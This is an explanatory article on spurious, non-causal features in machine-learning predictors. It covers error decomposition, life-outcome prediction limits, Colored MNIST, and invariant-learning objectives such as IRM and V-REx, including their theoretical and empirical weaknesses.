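# Spurious and non-causal inputs in learned predictors, and the training objectives meant to ignore them

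## What a predictor learns and which part of its error can be removed

In machine learning, a predictor is a trained function that maps an input to a guess about an outcome. The input might be a photograph and the outcome the animal in it, or the input might be a loan application and the outcome whether the applicant repays. When the outcome is a category, the label is its true value. Training adjusts the function until its guesses fit a large set of past examples, and any pattern that improves the fit can end up in the function. Some of these patterns reflect what causes the outcome, but others reflect where, when or how people collected the data, and a predictor that relies on those may fail on data from elsewhere.

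*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem with a thought experiment about cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network trained to tell the animals apart can get a low training error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones. A network that does this misclassifies easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches.

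Training needs a number to minimize. A loss measures how bad a single guess is; for a numerical outcome the usual choice is the squared difference between the guess and the truth. The training objective is the full quantity that training minimizes, which is a loss on the data, often with an added penalty. Standard training has no penalty aimed at spurious patterns. It minimizes the average loss over the pooled training data, a method known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n examples with inputs xᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, ERM looks for the function f with the smallest value of

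(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The formula has no term for where an example came from. In practice, examples come from several environments, which are sources of data such as hospitals or time periods, each with its own joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data people later use it on. Common practice hides such differences. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of its successor, MNIST, shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the two sets more alike but discards information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

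### Where non-causal correlations come from

A feature is any property of the input, from the value of one pixel to the presence of grass. A feature is causal if changing it would change the outcome. A spurious feature correlates with the outcome in the training data, but that correlation can change in other data. A spurious feature that a trained model relies on is called a shortcut. A nuisance is any variation in the input that the prediction should not depend on, whether or not it correlates with the outcome. For example, the brightness of a photograph is a nuisance when the task is to name the animal.

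A feature that does not cause the outcome can still correlate with it in three ways. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, draw them as causal graphs, where an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. In the diagrams below, A is the non-causal feature, Y is the outcome, U is an unrecorded third variable, and S is a condition that an example must meet to enter the dataset. The last row adds an input with no link to the outcome.

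| Source of the correlation | Diagram | What can change it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A ← U → Y | U becomes rarer or more frequent |
| Effect of the outcome | Y → A | The process by which Y produces A |
| Selection of the data | A → S ← Y, with only S = 1 in the data | The rule for entering the dataset |
| None (pure noise) | A     Y | Nothing; any correlation is luck of the sample |

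*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a common cause with a model that predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. Suppose that books attract more positive reviews than other products, and that book buyers also give more helpful votes. Product type then creates a correlation between positive tone and helpful votes, even though the tone itself earns no votes. If books are rare in the training data but common in use, the strength of that correlation will differ between training and use.

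An effect of the outcome can be just as useful to a predictor as a cause. For example, models trained on the MultiNLI dataset judge how two sentences are related, including whether one contradicts the other. Contradicting sentences in the dataset tend to contain negation words. Kaur and colleagues treat these words as an effect of the contradiction label and note that the relationship may not always hold.

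Selection is the least intuitive source because A and Y need no connection outside the dataset. Veitch and colleagues imagine a training set limited to films with at least 100 reviews. With invented numbers, suppose that 50 of 100 horror films and 50 of 100 romantic comedies are excellent. Among the horror films, 40 of the excellent ones and 5 of the others reach 100 reviews. Among the comedies, 45 of the excellent ones and 45 of the others do. In the resulting dataset, 89 percent of the horror films are excellent, against 50 percent of the comedies. A model trained on it will rate a film higher for being horror, although horror films have no advantage in the full catalogue. In a causal graph, S is a collider, a variable with two arrows running into it. *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks* (2020) names this mechanism as a frequent cause of shifts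 between datasets.

Pure noise does not correlate with the outcome in the population, so unlimited data would drive its weight in the predictor to zero. In a finite sample, some noise features correlate with the outcome by chance. With 2,121 people and 15,000 pure-noise features, about 300 of the features would show a correlation stronger than 0.05. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used data of roughly this size and removed features with extremely low base rates because they introduced such chance correlations. A nuisance that is independent of the outcome can also cause errors when it changes the input. Hospitals stain tissue slides differently, and a new hospital's stain can make a tumor detector less accurate because it alters the pixels, even where the stain carries no information about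 tumors.

Researchers disagree about what "spurious" should mean. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) suggests, as one option, calling every correlation that persists when the data distribution shifts causal and every other one spurious. This definition is convenient for designing algorithms, but if infections produce fevers everywhere, it would make fever a cause of infection. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) separates stability from causation and counts some effects of the label among the stable features. The distinction matters whenever the outcome produces the input. For example, when a model infers a reviewer's star rating from a review whose wording the rating influenced, a rule that admitted only causes of the rating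 would exclude the text the model needs.

Whether an input is spurious also depends partly on the analyst's choices. In the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024), the background of a bird photograph is spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its body, but relevant if the task is to classify it by its habitat, even though the data are the same. Veitch and colleagues likewise let the analyst judge whether a film's genre is a fair clue to its rating.

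### Splitting the error

How much a predictor could gain from any input, causal or not, depends on how much of its error is removable in the first place. For squared error there is an exact answer. Let m(x) be the average outcome among all cases whose input is x, and let g(x) be the prediction of a model trained on a random sample. For a new case with input x,

Y − g(x) = (Y − m(x)) + (m(x) − g(x))

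Now square both sides and average over new cases and over possible training samples. The cross term disappears, because the new outcome scatters around m(x) with mean zero and does so independently of the training sample. This leaves

E[(Y − g(x))²] = Var(Y | x) + E[(m(x) − g(x))²]

The variance of Y at x is the irreducible error. Two cases with the same input get the same prediction, so if their outcomes differ, no function of x can be right about both, and the best it can do is to predict their mean. The other term is the reducible error. It splits again in the same way. Let ḡ(x) be the prediction averaged over all training samples of the given size. Adding and subtracting ḡ(x) inside the square gives

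E[(m(x) − g(x))²] = (m(x) − ḡ(x))² + E[(g(x) − ḡ(x))²]

and the cross term drops out once more, since g(x) averages to ḡ(x) by definition. Averaged over all inputs, the whole identity reads: expected squared error = irreducible error + squared bias + variance.

Bias is the error of a model that is wrong on average, as when a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship. More data will not remove it, but a more flexible model may. Variance is the error that comes from chance differences between training samples, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Each input of pure noise adds to the variance because it gives the training procedure more chance patterns to fit.

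### What "irreducible" depends on

The irreducible term depends on the chosen inputs and the data distribution, though not on the model, so it is not a property of the world alone. Sociologists who try to predict how people's lives turn out have examined this especially closely.

Their main source is the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed thousands of children born around 2000 in large American cities. In a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers used the study's records from birth to age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades. For grades, they had 12,942 features and 2,121 training cases, and the best entry reached an R² of 0.19, where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect prediction.

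To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades the winning algorithm had predicted badly. They split error as above, calling the reducible part "learning error", and trace the irreducible part to three sources. The first is events that happen after the input data were collected. A girl they call Bella lost her father after age 9, her mother became depressed, and Bella's schoolwork collapsed. Charles, whose predicted grade average was 3.15, reported 1.75 for a term in which he attended school online from the basement, where he often played video games. The second is facts that a survey could have recorded but did not. Lola's average was 3.75 against a predicted 3.04, perhaps because an elderly neighbor got her ready for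 school and her grandparents took the family in. The third is coarse measurement. Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four answers, but the interview revealed physical fights and calls to the police. Her average was 1.25, while the algorithm had predicted 2.71.

A finer question would have moved part of Hennessey's error out of the irreducible term, and a question about neighbors might have done the same for Lola. For Bella, only a later cut-off date would help. Adding features lowers the irreducible error but may raise the learning error, because the data must then cover far more combinations of answers. Even if all 12,942 features were yes-or-no answers, there would be 2 to the power 12,942 possible combinations. Adding cases lowers only the learning error. The interviews cannot establish how much of the missing 0.81 belongs to each term,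 and explaining a bad grade afterward does not show that anyone could have used the explanation to predict it.

Cantrell and colleagues tested whether grades are an unusually hard target by applying one automated procedure to 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. At the median, a regression on a single feature came within 0.01 of the full procedure. A few outcomes were far more predictable, including household income at 0.53 and height at 0.62. A model with only two inputs, sex and height percentile at age 9, also reached 0.62 for height. The second input is an earlier measurement of nearly the same quantity, and most outcomes had no input that predictive.

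The clearest test of whether more rows can make up for missing columns is a Dutch prediction challenge. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One dataset was a survey with 987 usable training cases, and the other was the national registers, with about 4 million. The best survey model had an F1 score of 0.76 and the best register model 0.59, where F1 combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model found. Part of the gap arose because births were more common in the survey sample. Adjusting for this lowered the survey score to 0.63, close to the register score, although the survey had only about one row for every 4,000 in the registers. The survey had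 asked people whether they intended to have a child, and a regression on that answer alone scored 0.64. In the register data, adding rows beyond about 100,000 brought only marginal gains. More rows reduce variance, but they don't add information that was never recorded, such as people's intentions.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated a ceiling. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership and intention matter, and left the month of conception, the survival of the pregnancy and the failure of contraception to chance. A model given all three determinants scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the simulated survey, depending on how many births the simulation attributed to failed contraception. The real models therefore fall short by more than this kind of chance can explain. The true ceiling could be higher, because genetic data might predict some of what the simulation treats as luck,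 or lower, because the simulation leaves out luck in jobs and relationships. They call much of the chance variation "likely irreducible in practice".

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to how the word "irreducible" is used. They write that statements about irreducibility are "entirely conditional on information sets", and that an outcome that cannot be predicted from one set of features may be trivial to predict from another. They reserve the word for aleatoric error, the randomness that would remain with perfect measurement and a perfect model, and argue that nobody can know how close research has come to it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly concludes that scores from the Fragile Families Challenge support the claim that prediction from typically available data will be poor, but not that lives are inherently unpredictable. The objection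 is sound, but it applies more to the headlines about this work than to the work itself. Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error by the task from the start, and say that changing the task is the only way to lower it.

### Error that comes from a shift

All these studies tested their models on people from the same population and years as the training cases. A Dutch agency that wanted to forecast births for 2024 to 2026 would have to train on earlier outcomes and hope the relationships still held. Yan and Rahal state that their decomposition has the same restriction, because it assumes no distribution shift.

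Without that assumption a further part of the error appears. Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution in use, and let m_P(x) and m_Q(x) be the average outcome at input x under each. Given unlimited data from P, a sufficiently flexible model converges to m_P, so that its bias and variance under P are both zero. Its expected squared error under Q is

E_Q[(Y − m_P(X))²] = E_Q[Var_Q(Y | X)] + E_Q[(m_Q(X) − m_P(X))²]

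The first term on the right is the irreducible error in the new setting. The second is the error caused by the shift, and more data from P cannot reduce it, because the model has already learned P perfectly. Data from Q would reduce it, and so might a training objective that discourages the model from relying on relationships that are likely to change. If the distribution of inputs changes but the average outcome at each input stays the same, the second term is zero wherever the training data covered the new inputs.

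This example follows one by Arjovsky and colleagues, with different numbers. Let X1, N and M be independent, with mean 0 and variances 1, 1 and 0.25. Let Y = X1 + N and X2 = Y + M, where N and M are noise. The causal diagram is X1 → Y → X2, so X1 is a cause of the outcome Y and X2 is an effect of it. For example, X1 could be exposure to a virus, Y the severity of the illness, and X2 the reading of an instrument that measures a symptom.

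A predictor that uses X1 alone can do no better than to guess X1 itself, and its error is the variance of N, which is 1. Now allow both inputs, with weights a and b. Substituting the definitions,

aX1 + bX2 − Y = (a + b − 1)X1 − (1 − b)N + bM

so the expected squared error is (a + b − 1)² + (1 − b)² + 0.25b². Choosing a = 1 − b removes the first term. The remainder is smallest at b = 0.8, so least squares gives 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2, with an error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. The input that causes nothing gets four times the weight of the input that causes the outcome. Dropping X1 altogether would raise the error only to about 0.22.

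Then the instrument gets worse, and the variance of M rises from 0.25 to 4. The relation between X1 and Y has not changed. The old predictor's error is now 0.04 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.6, well above the error of 1 from using X1 alone. The best weights in the new environment are 0.8 and 0.2, which give an error of 0.8. So 0.8 of the old predictor's error is irreducible in the new environment, and the other 1.8 comes from the shift. Training on a billion more examples from the good instrument would only bring the weights closer to 0.2 and 0.8.

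| Predictor | Error when M has variance 0.25 | Error when M has variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2 (least squares, first environment) | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 X1 + 0.2 X2 (least squares, second environment) | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| 0.68 X1 + 0.32 X2 (least squares, both pooled equally) | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Pooling the two environments, as ERM does, reduces the damage but leaves the predictor dependent on X2. If the variance of M rose to 20 in a third environment, the pooled predictor's error would be about 2.5. An instrument stuck at a large constant value would be worse still, because the error of any predictor that puts weight on X2 grows with the square of that constant. Arjovsky and colleagues make this argument for X1. In their version, the variance of X1 and of the noise in Y is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Least squares on both inputs gives X2 a weight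 of 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second, while the regression on X1 alone has a coefficient of 1 in both. That coefficient is an invariance, meaning that it stays the same when the environment changes. If environments may alter X1 and X2 in any way, and the noise in Y stays within bounds, only the rule that uses X1 alone has a finite worst-case error.

Getting this guarantee from X1 alone means accepting an error of 1 in the first environment, where 0.2 was possible. Even with the bad instrument, X1 alone does slightly worse than the best use of both inputs. It has a lower error than the original predictor only when the variance of M exceeds 1.5. Whether to ignore X2 therefore depends on which environments one expects to face, and training data from a single environment contain no information about that. Colored digits, where color has the role of X2, became the standard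 test of methods that try to learn from several environments which inputs to ignore.

Using the non-causal input X2 lowers error on the training distribution from 1 to 0.2, so any procedure that minimizes average training error will use it, however good the optimizer and however large the dataset. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists the built-in preferences of architectures and learning algorithms as another cause of failure. It cites evidence that networks favor simple patterns, such as a background, over complicated ones, such as an object's shape, even when both predict the label equally well. Accuracy can't explain the use of the spurious feature in that case, so the explanation must lie in how the optimizer searches.

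## Colored digits and the search for a rule that holds in every environment

Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which color, like X2 above, is an effect of the label. Color predicts the label well in training, but the correlation reverses at test time. Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset to test whether a training objective could make a network ignore color when nobody had marked color as misleading.

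They gave the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1, and then flipped each label with probability 0.25. Next they colored each image according to its label after the flip, red for 1 and green for 0, but used the wrong color for some images. The share of wrong colors is 20 percent in one training environment, 10 percent in the other and 90 percent in the test environment. Two simple rules would have these accuracies:

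| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the color | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Over the pooled training data, color predicts the label correctly in 85 percent of images and shape in 75 percent. Color is right and shape wrong in 21 percent of images (0.85 × 0.25), and the reverse holds in 11 percent (0.15 × 0.75). The most accurate rule therefore follows color whenever the two conflict, so combining color with shape does not improve accuracy.

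Color helps lower the training loss because even the best predictor that uses only shape gets 25 percent of the labels wrong. The color follows the label after the flip, so it carries information about the flips that shape lacks. Without flips, shape would predict every label and color would add nothing. If 10 percent of the labels were flipped, shape would be right 90 percent of the time and would be more accurate than color, but color would still lower the training loss. The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true label, and a model can lower it by being more confident when shape and color agree.

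Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the two training environments and averaged the results over ten runs. One of the training objectives they used was invariant risk minimization (IRM), which they introduced in the same paper.

| Training | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

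The ERM network's training accuracy of 87.4 percent is above the 85 percent that color and shape allow, so it must have memorized some training labels. IRM raised test accuracy by 50 points but remained 6 points below the grayscale network, and its results varied more from run to run. IRM is meant for cases in which people know which environment each example came from but not which feature is misleading. If they knew that color was misleading, they could delete it.

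Two simpler ways of using that knowledge fail here. Minimizing the error in the worst training environment still selects color, because that error is 20 percent for color and 25 percent for shape. Admitting only features whose distribution is the same in every environment also fails to exclude color, because about half the images are red in all three.

### Invariant causal prediction

IRM grew out of invariant causal prediction, a statistical method that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016. If a regression uses exactly the direct causes of an outcome, its errors should have the same distribution in every environment, provided that no environment changes how the outcome itself arises. The method therefore fits a regression on every subset of the inputs and tests whether the errors have the same distribution across environments. It returns the inputs that appear in every subset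 that passes.

In the example with X1, Y and X2, the regression on X1 passes because its error is 1 with either instrument. The regression on both inputs fails because its error is 0.2 with the good instrument and 0.8 with the bad one. The empty subset also passes, because the variance of Y is 2 in both environments. The method returns only inputs that belong to every passing subset, so here it returns nothing. It would return X1 if the environments also differed in the variance of X1. This rule protects against false claims of causation, but it often leaves few inputs for prediction. In simulations with 20 inputs and three environments, Arjovsky and colleagues found that the method rejected most of the true causes.

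The search also quickly becomes impractical, since 20 inputs have about a million subsets. For images it makes little sense, because a single pixel does not cause a label.

### The IRM constraint

IRM replaces the choice among inputs with a learned representation. An encoder Φ turns the input into a list of numbers, and a classifier w turns that list into a prediction. Writing Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, the problem is

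minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

The constraint requires a single classifier w, applied to the output of the encoder Φ, to be the best possible in each environment. If Φ keeps only a digit's color, the best classifier gives a red image an 80 percent chance of label 1 in the first environment and a 90 percent chance in the second. No single w matches both, so the constraint excludes this Φ. It excludes a Φ that keeps both color and shape for the same reason. If Φ keeps only shape, the label matches the shape 75 percent of the time in both environments, so the same w is best in both. An encoder that discards everything also satisfies the constraint, since the best prediction is then 50 percent in every environment, but its loss is higher. Minimizing the loss among the permitted encoders therefore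 selects the one that keeps only shape.

For squared loss and cross-entropy, the constraint amounts to requiring that the average outcome at each value of Φ be the same in all training environments. The distribution of inputs and the amount of noise in the outcome may still differ between environments. Invariant causal prediction does not allow the noise to change, because it compares the whole distribution of errors across environments.

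### IRMv1 and the dummy classifier

The constraint is hard to enforce because it contains a separate minimization for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, weighted by λ, that measures how far w is from being the best classifier in each environment.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" measures how far the shared classifier w is from optimal in an environment by the slope of that environment's loss at w. This slope is zero when w is the environment's best linear classifier. The distance between w and that best classifier is a less useful measure for training. Suppose that the representation consists of X1 and c times X2, and that training should shrink c to zero. As c shrinks, each environment's best classifier can compensate with a weight proportional to 1/c on the second entry. The distance therefore grows without limit near c = 0 and drops only at exactly zero,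 which gradual training cannot reach. The slope changes smoothly with c.

There is another loophole. Making Φ ten times smaller and w ten times larger leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the slope. Fixing w closes it. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that w can be the single number 1 without any loss of generality. The whole network then becomes Φ and outputs a score, and w is a "dummy" classifier, a constant factor of 1 that multiplies the score and that training never changes. The resulting objective, IRMv1, is

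Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in environment e. For a classifier, larger scores mean more confidence. A model that predicts from color with 85 percent confidence has the right confidence for the pooled data, but it is too confident in the first environment, where the derivative is +0.087, and not confident enough in the second, where it is −0.087. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled loss, so ERM has nothing to correct. IRMv1 squares the derivatives before adding them, which gives a penalty of 0.015. A model that predicts from shape with 75 percent confidence has a derivative of zero in both environments.

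The penalty is small compared with how much using color reduces the loss. Summed over the two environments, the cross-entropy is 0.85 for the color model and 1.12 for the shape model. With the penalty included, the shape model has the lower total only if λ exceeds about 19.

### Penalizing differences in risk

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues proposed the main variant, risk extrapolation, in 2021. The version known as V-REx drops the dummy classifier and penalizes the variance of the average loss, or risk, across the m training environments:

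Σₑ Rᵉ(Φ) + β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ)

Penalizing variance in risk makes sense because differences among the training environments may continue in the same direction elsewhere. The color rule's error rises from 10 percent in one training environment to 20 percent in the other, and reaches 90 percent in the test environment. A rule with equal errors in training gives less reason to expect such an increase. If error rates serve as the risk, the variance is 0.0025 for color and zero for shape. Minimizing the mean risk plus β times the variance then favors shape over color when β exceeds 40.

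V-REx works on Colored MNIST because the label noise is 25 percent in every environment. In the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the noise in Y differs between environments, so the rule that uses only the cause X1 has risks of 10 and 20. V-REx penalizes the rule for this difference even though the rule is invariant, while IRMv1 gives it no penalty. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether the outcome is equally noisy in every environment, which is often unknown.

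### Too few environments

Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments. With more spurious features, two environments may not be enough. Let A and B be two effects of the outcome Y. In the first environment, A is Y plus noise and B is 2Y plus noise. In the second, the coefficients are swapped. Each feature's relation to Y changes between environments, but A + B equals 3Y plus noise in both. A rule based on the sum therefore meets the IRM constraint, and if the noise is small, it also has a lower loss than the causal rule. In a new environment where A and B both equal −Y plus noise, its predictions have the wrong sign.

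A third training environment in which A and B both equal Y plus noise would show that the sum is not stable. In general, m environments provide m − 1 differences, and when there are more spurious features than differences, some combination of those features looks stable in every environment. In 2020 Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved a similar result for a linear classification model. If the environments do not outnumber the spurious dimensions, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy the IRM constraint and have a lower error than the best invariant predictor. For nonlinear models, they constructed predictors that nearly satisfy the constraint in training but behave like ERM on sufficiently different data.

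The original guarantee for IRM, by Arjovsky and colleagues, has a similar requirement. For d inputs and a linear representation of rank r, it requires more than d − r + d/r environments that differ in sufficiently varied ways. With 100 inputs and a rank of 10, that means more than 100 environments. They remark that two environments often suffice in practice. They could not prove a nonlinear version of the guarantee.

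### Rules that escape the IRMv1 penalty

Even with enough environments, IRMv1 can select the wrong rule, because its derivative measures only whether scaling all the scores by a common factor would lower the loss. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether some non-invariant predictors could keep both the penalty and the loss low. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues showed in 2021 that they can, on very simple problems modeled on IRM's examples.

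A rule that uses color can achieve a lower IRMv1 objective than one that uses shape alone. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the loss is squared error, and shape is wrong in 10 percent of cases, while color is wrong in 20 percent in one environment and 25 percent in the other. The best rule based on shape alone outputs +0.8 or −0.8 and has a loss of 0.36 in both environments. A second rule also takes its sign from shape, but its output has magnitude 0.956 when color agrees with shape and 0.294 when it does not. These outputs are slightly too large when the two agree and too small when they conflict, and in each environment the two errors cancel exactly in the derivative that IRMv1 penalizes. The second rule therefore has zero penalty, and its losses are 0.30 and 0.33, so its IRMv1 objective is lower than that of the shape rule at any value of λ. If color is wrong in 90 percent of cases, however,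 its loss rises to 0.76, while the shape rule's stays at 0.36.

The rule still classifies 90 percent of cases correctly, since only its confidence depends on color. V-REx would penalize it because its losses differ between the environments. When the same calculation uses the error rates of Colored MNIST, the shape rule has the lowest loss of all rules that incur no penalty, so the standard test does not reveal this weakness.

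### The conflict between loss and penalty

The IRMv1 penalty is zero for the invariant predictor, but also for a network that outputs zero for every image. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues show that the solutions can form several disconnected regions, one of which contains the zero predictor. The result of training then depends on the starting weights. A λ that is large from the beginning can push the network toward uninformative outputs before it has learned any shapes, while with a small λ the network keeps relying on color. The original paper's sample code multiplies the loss by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty at full weight, which corresponds to a λ of 100,000.

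A network with enough capacity can also satisfy the penalty by memorizing the training set. Once it predicts every training label with near certainty, its loss and the derivative are both close to zero in each environment, whether or not it relies on color for new images. The penalty can restrict such a network only before it has fitted the data, or if something else prevents memorization.

### When the data suffice but computation does not

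*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, ICML 2026) constructs a problem in which the data determine the invariant rule but, under an assumption, no efficient algorithm can find it.

In Zhou and colleagues' construction, each input has a long block Z and one extra number W. The outcome Y depends on Z only through a weighted sum of a few of its entries, and this relation is the same in every environment. W equals μₑY plus noise, where μₑ differs between environments, so W is an unstable effect of Y. An exhaustive search over all weighted sums finds the right one from a moderate number of examples, but its running time grows exponentially. Any algorithm that found the sum in polynomial time (bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) would solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume to be hard. The result needs only two environments.

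Comparing covariances between environments easily reveals that W is unstable. Only finding the few useful entries among the many in Z takes exponential time. The theorem thus shows that a stable signal can be hard to find even when the shortcut is easy to detect, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

The planted clique conjecture motivates the assumption. It concerns a random graph in which each pair of n points is connected with probability one half, and then k chosen points are all connected to each other. The conjecture holds that no polynomial-time algorithm can find these k points when k is well below the square root of n. Zhou and colleagues state that their assumption does not follow directly from known results about planted cliques. They also show that a simpler version of their sparse problem is easy because the covariance between Z and Y reveals the answer.

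Hardness assumptions deserve more suspicion than they did a year ago. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) reports that AI systems helped refute several central ones within weeks, each time through an algebraic algorithm. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. Its refutation does not refute the planted clique conjecture. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), the new 3-SAT algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential and far from polynomial. The hypothesis also concerned the hardest instances of a problem, while planted clique concerns random ones.

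No refutation of the planted clique conjecture was known as of early December 2026. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026) lists no polynomial-time method for smaller cliques, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) bases an encryption scheme partly on a stronger form of the conjecture. The evidence for the conjecture is decades of failed attempts to refute it and proofs that particular families of algorithms cannot succeed, so an algorithm of another kind could still succeed. The assumption behind the ICML result therefore still stands, but nobody has derived it from the conjecture.

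### Diversity and number of environments

The same paper also has a more practical finding, which is that the differences between environments matter more than their number. Zhou and colleagues define a separation γ, roughly the largest gap between environments in the average value of any one spurious input, given the stable inputs. With d input dimensions, k of them stable, and n examples from each of m environments, the expected squared error in locating the stable dimensions is at best proportional to

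k(d − k) / (n · m · γ²)

Doubling the separation helps as much as quadrupling the data. Dividing the same examples among more environments does not help by itself, because n and m appear only as the product n · m. In simulations with 20 inputs, the method identified 20 percent of the stable inputs when γ was 0.1 and 100 percent when γ was 0.6. Increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 raised the share identified from 70 to 100 percent.

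The formula holds only if the environments differ along every spurious direction, so the number of environments still matters. In the example with A and B, each feature's relation to Y changes considerably between the two environments, but the relation between their sum and Y does not, so comparing the environments doesn't reveal that the sum is spurious. Zhou and colleagues note that their general condition requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions. Additional environments help when they vary along new spurious directions, but near copies of existing ones only increase the sample size.

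The test on images supports the theory less clearly. It used an easier version of Colored MNIST and measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and color where the model does worst. When the training environments were identical, ERM scored 54 percent and IRM 61. When their rates of wrong colors differed by 0.8, ERM scored 76 and IRM 84. The difference helped both methods about equally. IRM's 7-point lead in the identical environments cannot come from comparing them, since identical environments contain no information about which feature is unstable.

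### Three kinds of shortcut in text

Tuned ERM matches invariance methods on broad benchmarks, which has left it unclear whether IRM is useful beyond colored digits. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested whether IRM's success depends on how the shortcut arises. They used three text datasets: book reviews that readers did or did not find helpful, news articles on four topics, and plot descriptions of thrillers and romances. In each dataset they created a shortcut in three ways, which match the three sources of correlation described earlier. To make the shortcut an effect of the label, they inserted a particular word that agreed with the label in 70 percent of the texts in one training environment and 90 percent in the other. To give the shortcut and the label a common cause, they inserted a word that tracked a hidden variable that influenced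 the label. To create a shortcut through selection, they kept or dropped texts according to whether a feature already in the text agreed with the label. In the test data they inverted the shortcut completely.

| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
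| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

Each cell gives test accuracy with ERM and then with IRMv1. IRMv1 had higher test accuracy in all nine configurations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but was less accurate in all nine on data that resembled the training set, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. If some texts have an inverted shortcut and the rest resemble the training data, IRMv1 is more accurate overall once the share of inverted texts passes a threshold, which ranges from 4 to 36 percent depending on the configuration.

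Grunenwald and colleagues also confirmed the role of irreducible error. When they flipped more of the labels, the genuine content of the texts became less predictive, and the ERM models relied more on the shortcut and did worse on inverted data. The IRMv1 models changed little. IRMv1 had no advantage when the shortcut was equally strong in both training environments, but even a small difference in strength was enough for it to start reducing the model's reliance on the shortcut.

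Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM under favorable conditions. They froze the language model DistilBERT as the encoder and trained only a linear layer on its 768 outputs. This allows a clean comparison of the two objectives, but it also keeps the problem close to the linear case that the theory covers and limits the memorization that can make the penalty vanish in large networks. Each configuration also had a single designed shortcut that varied between two environments, so the problem of too few environments hardly arose.

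Two further experiments used less artificial cues. One task was to classify biographies by profession, where one of the two professions was typically male and the other typically female. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype in 99 percent of one training environment and 80 percent of the other, then reversed the link in the test data. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43 percent with ERM to 79 percent with IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8 to only 47 percent, still below chance.

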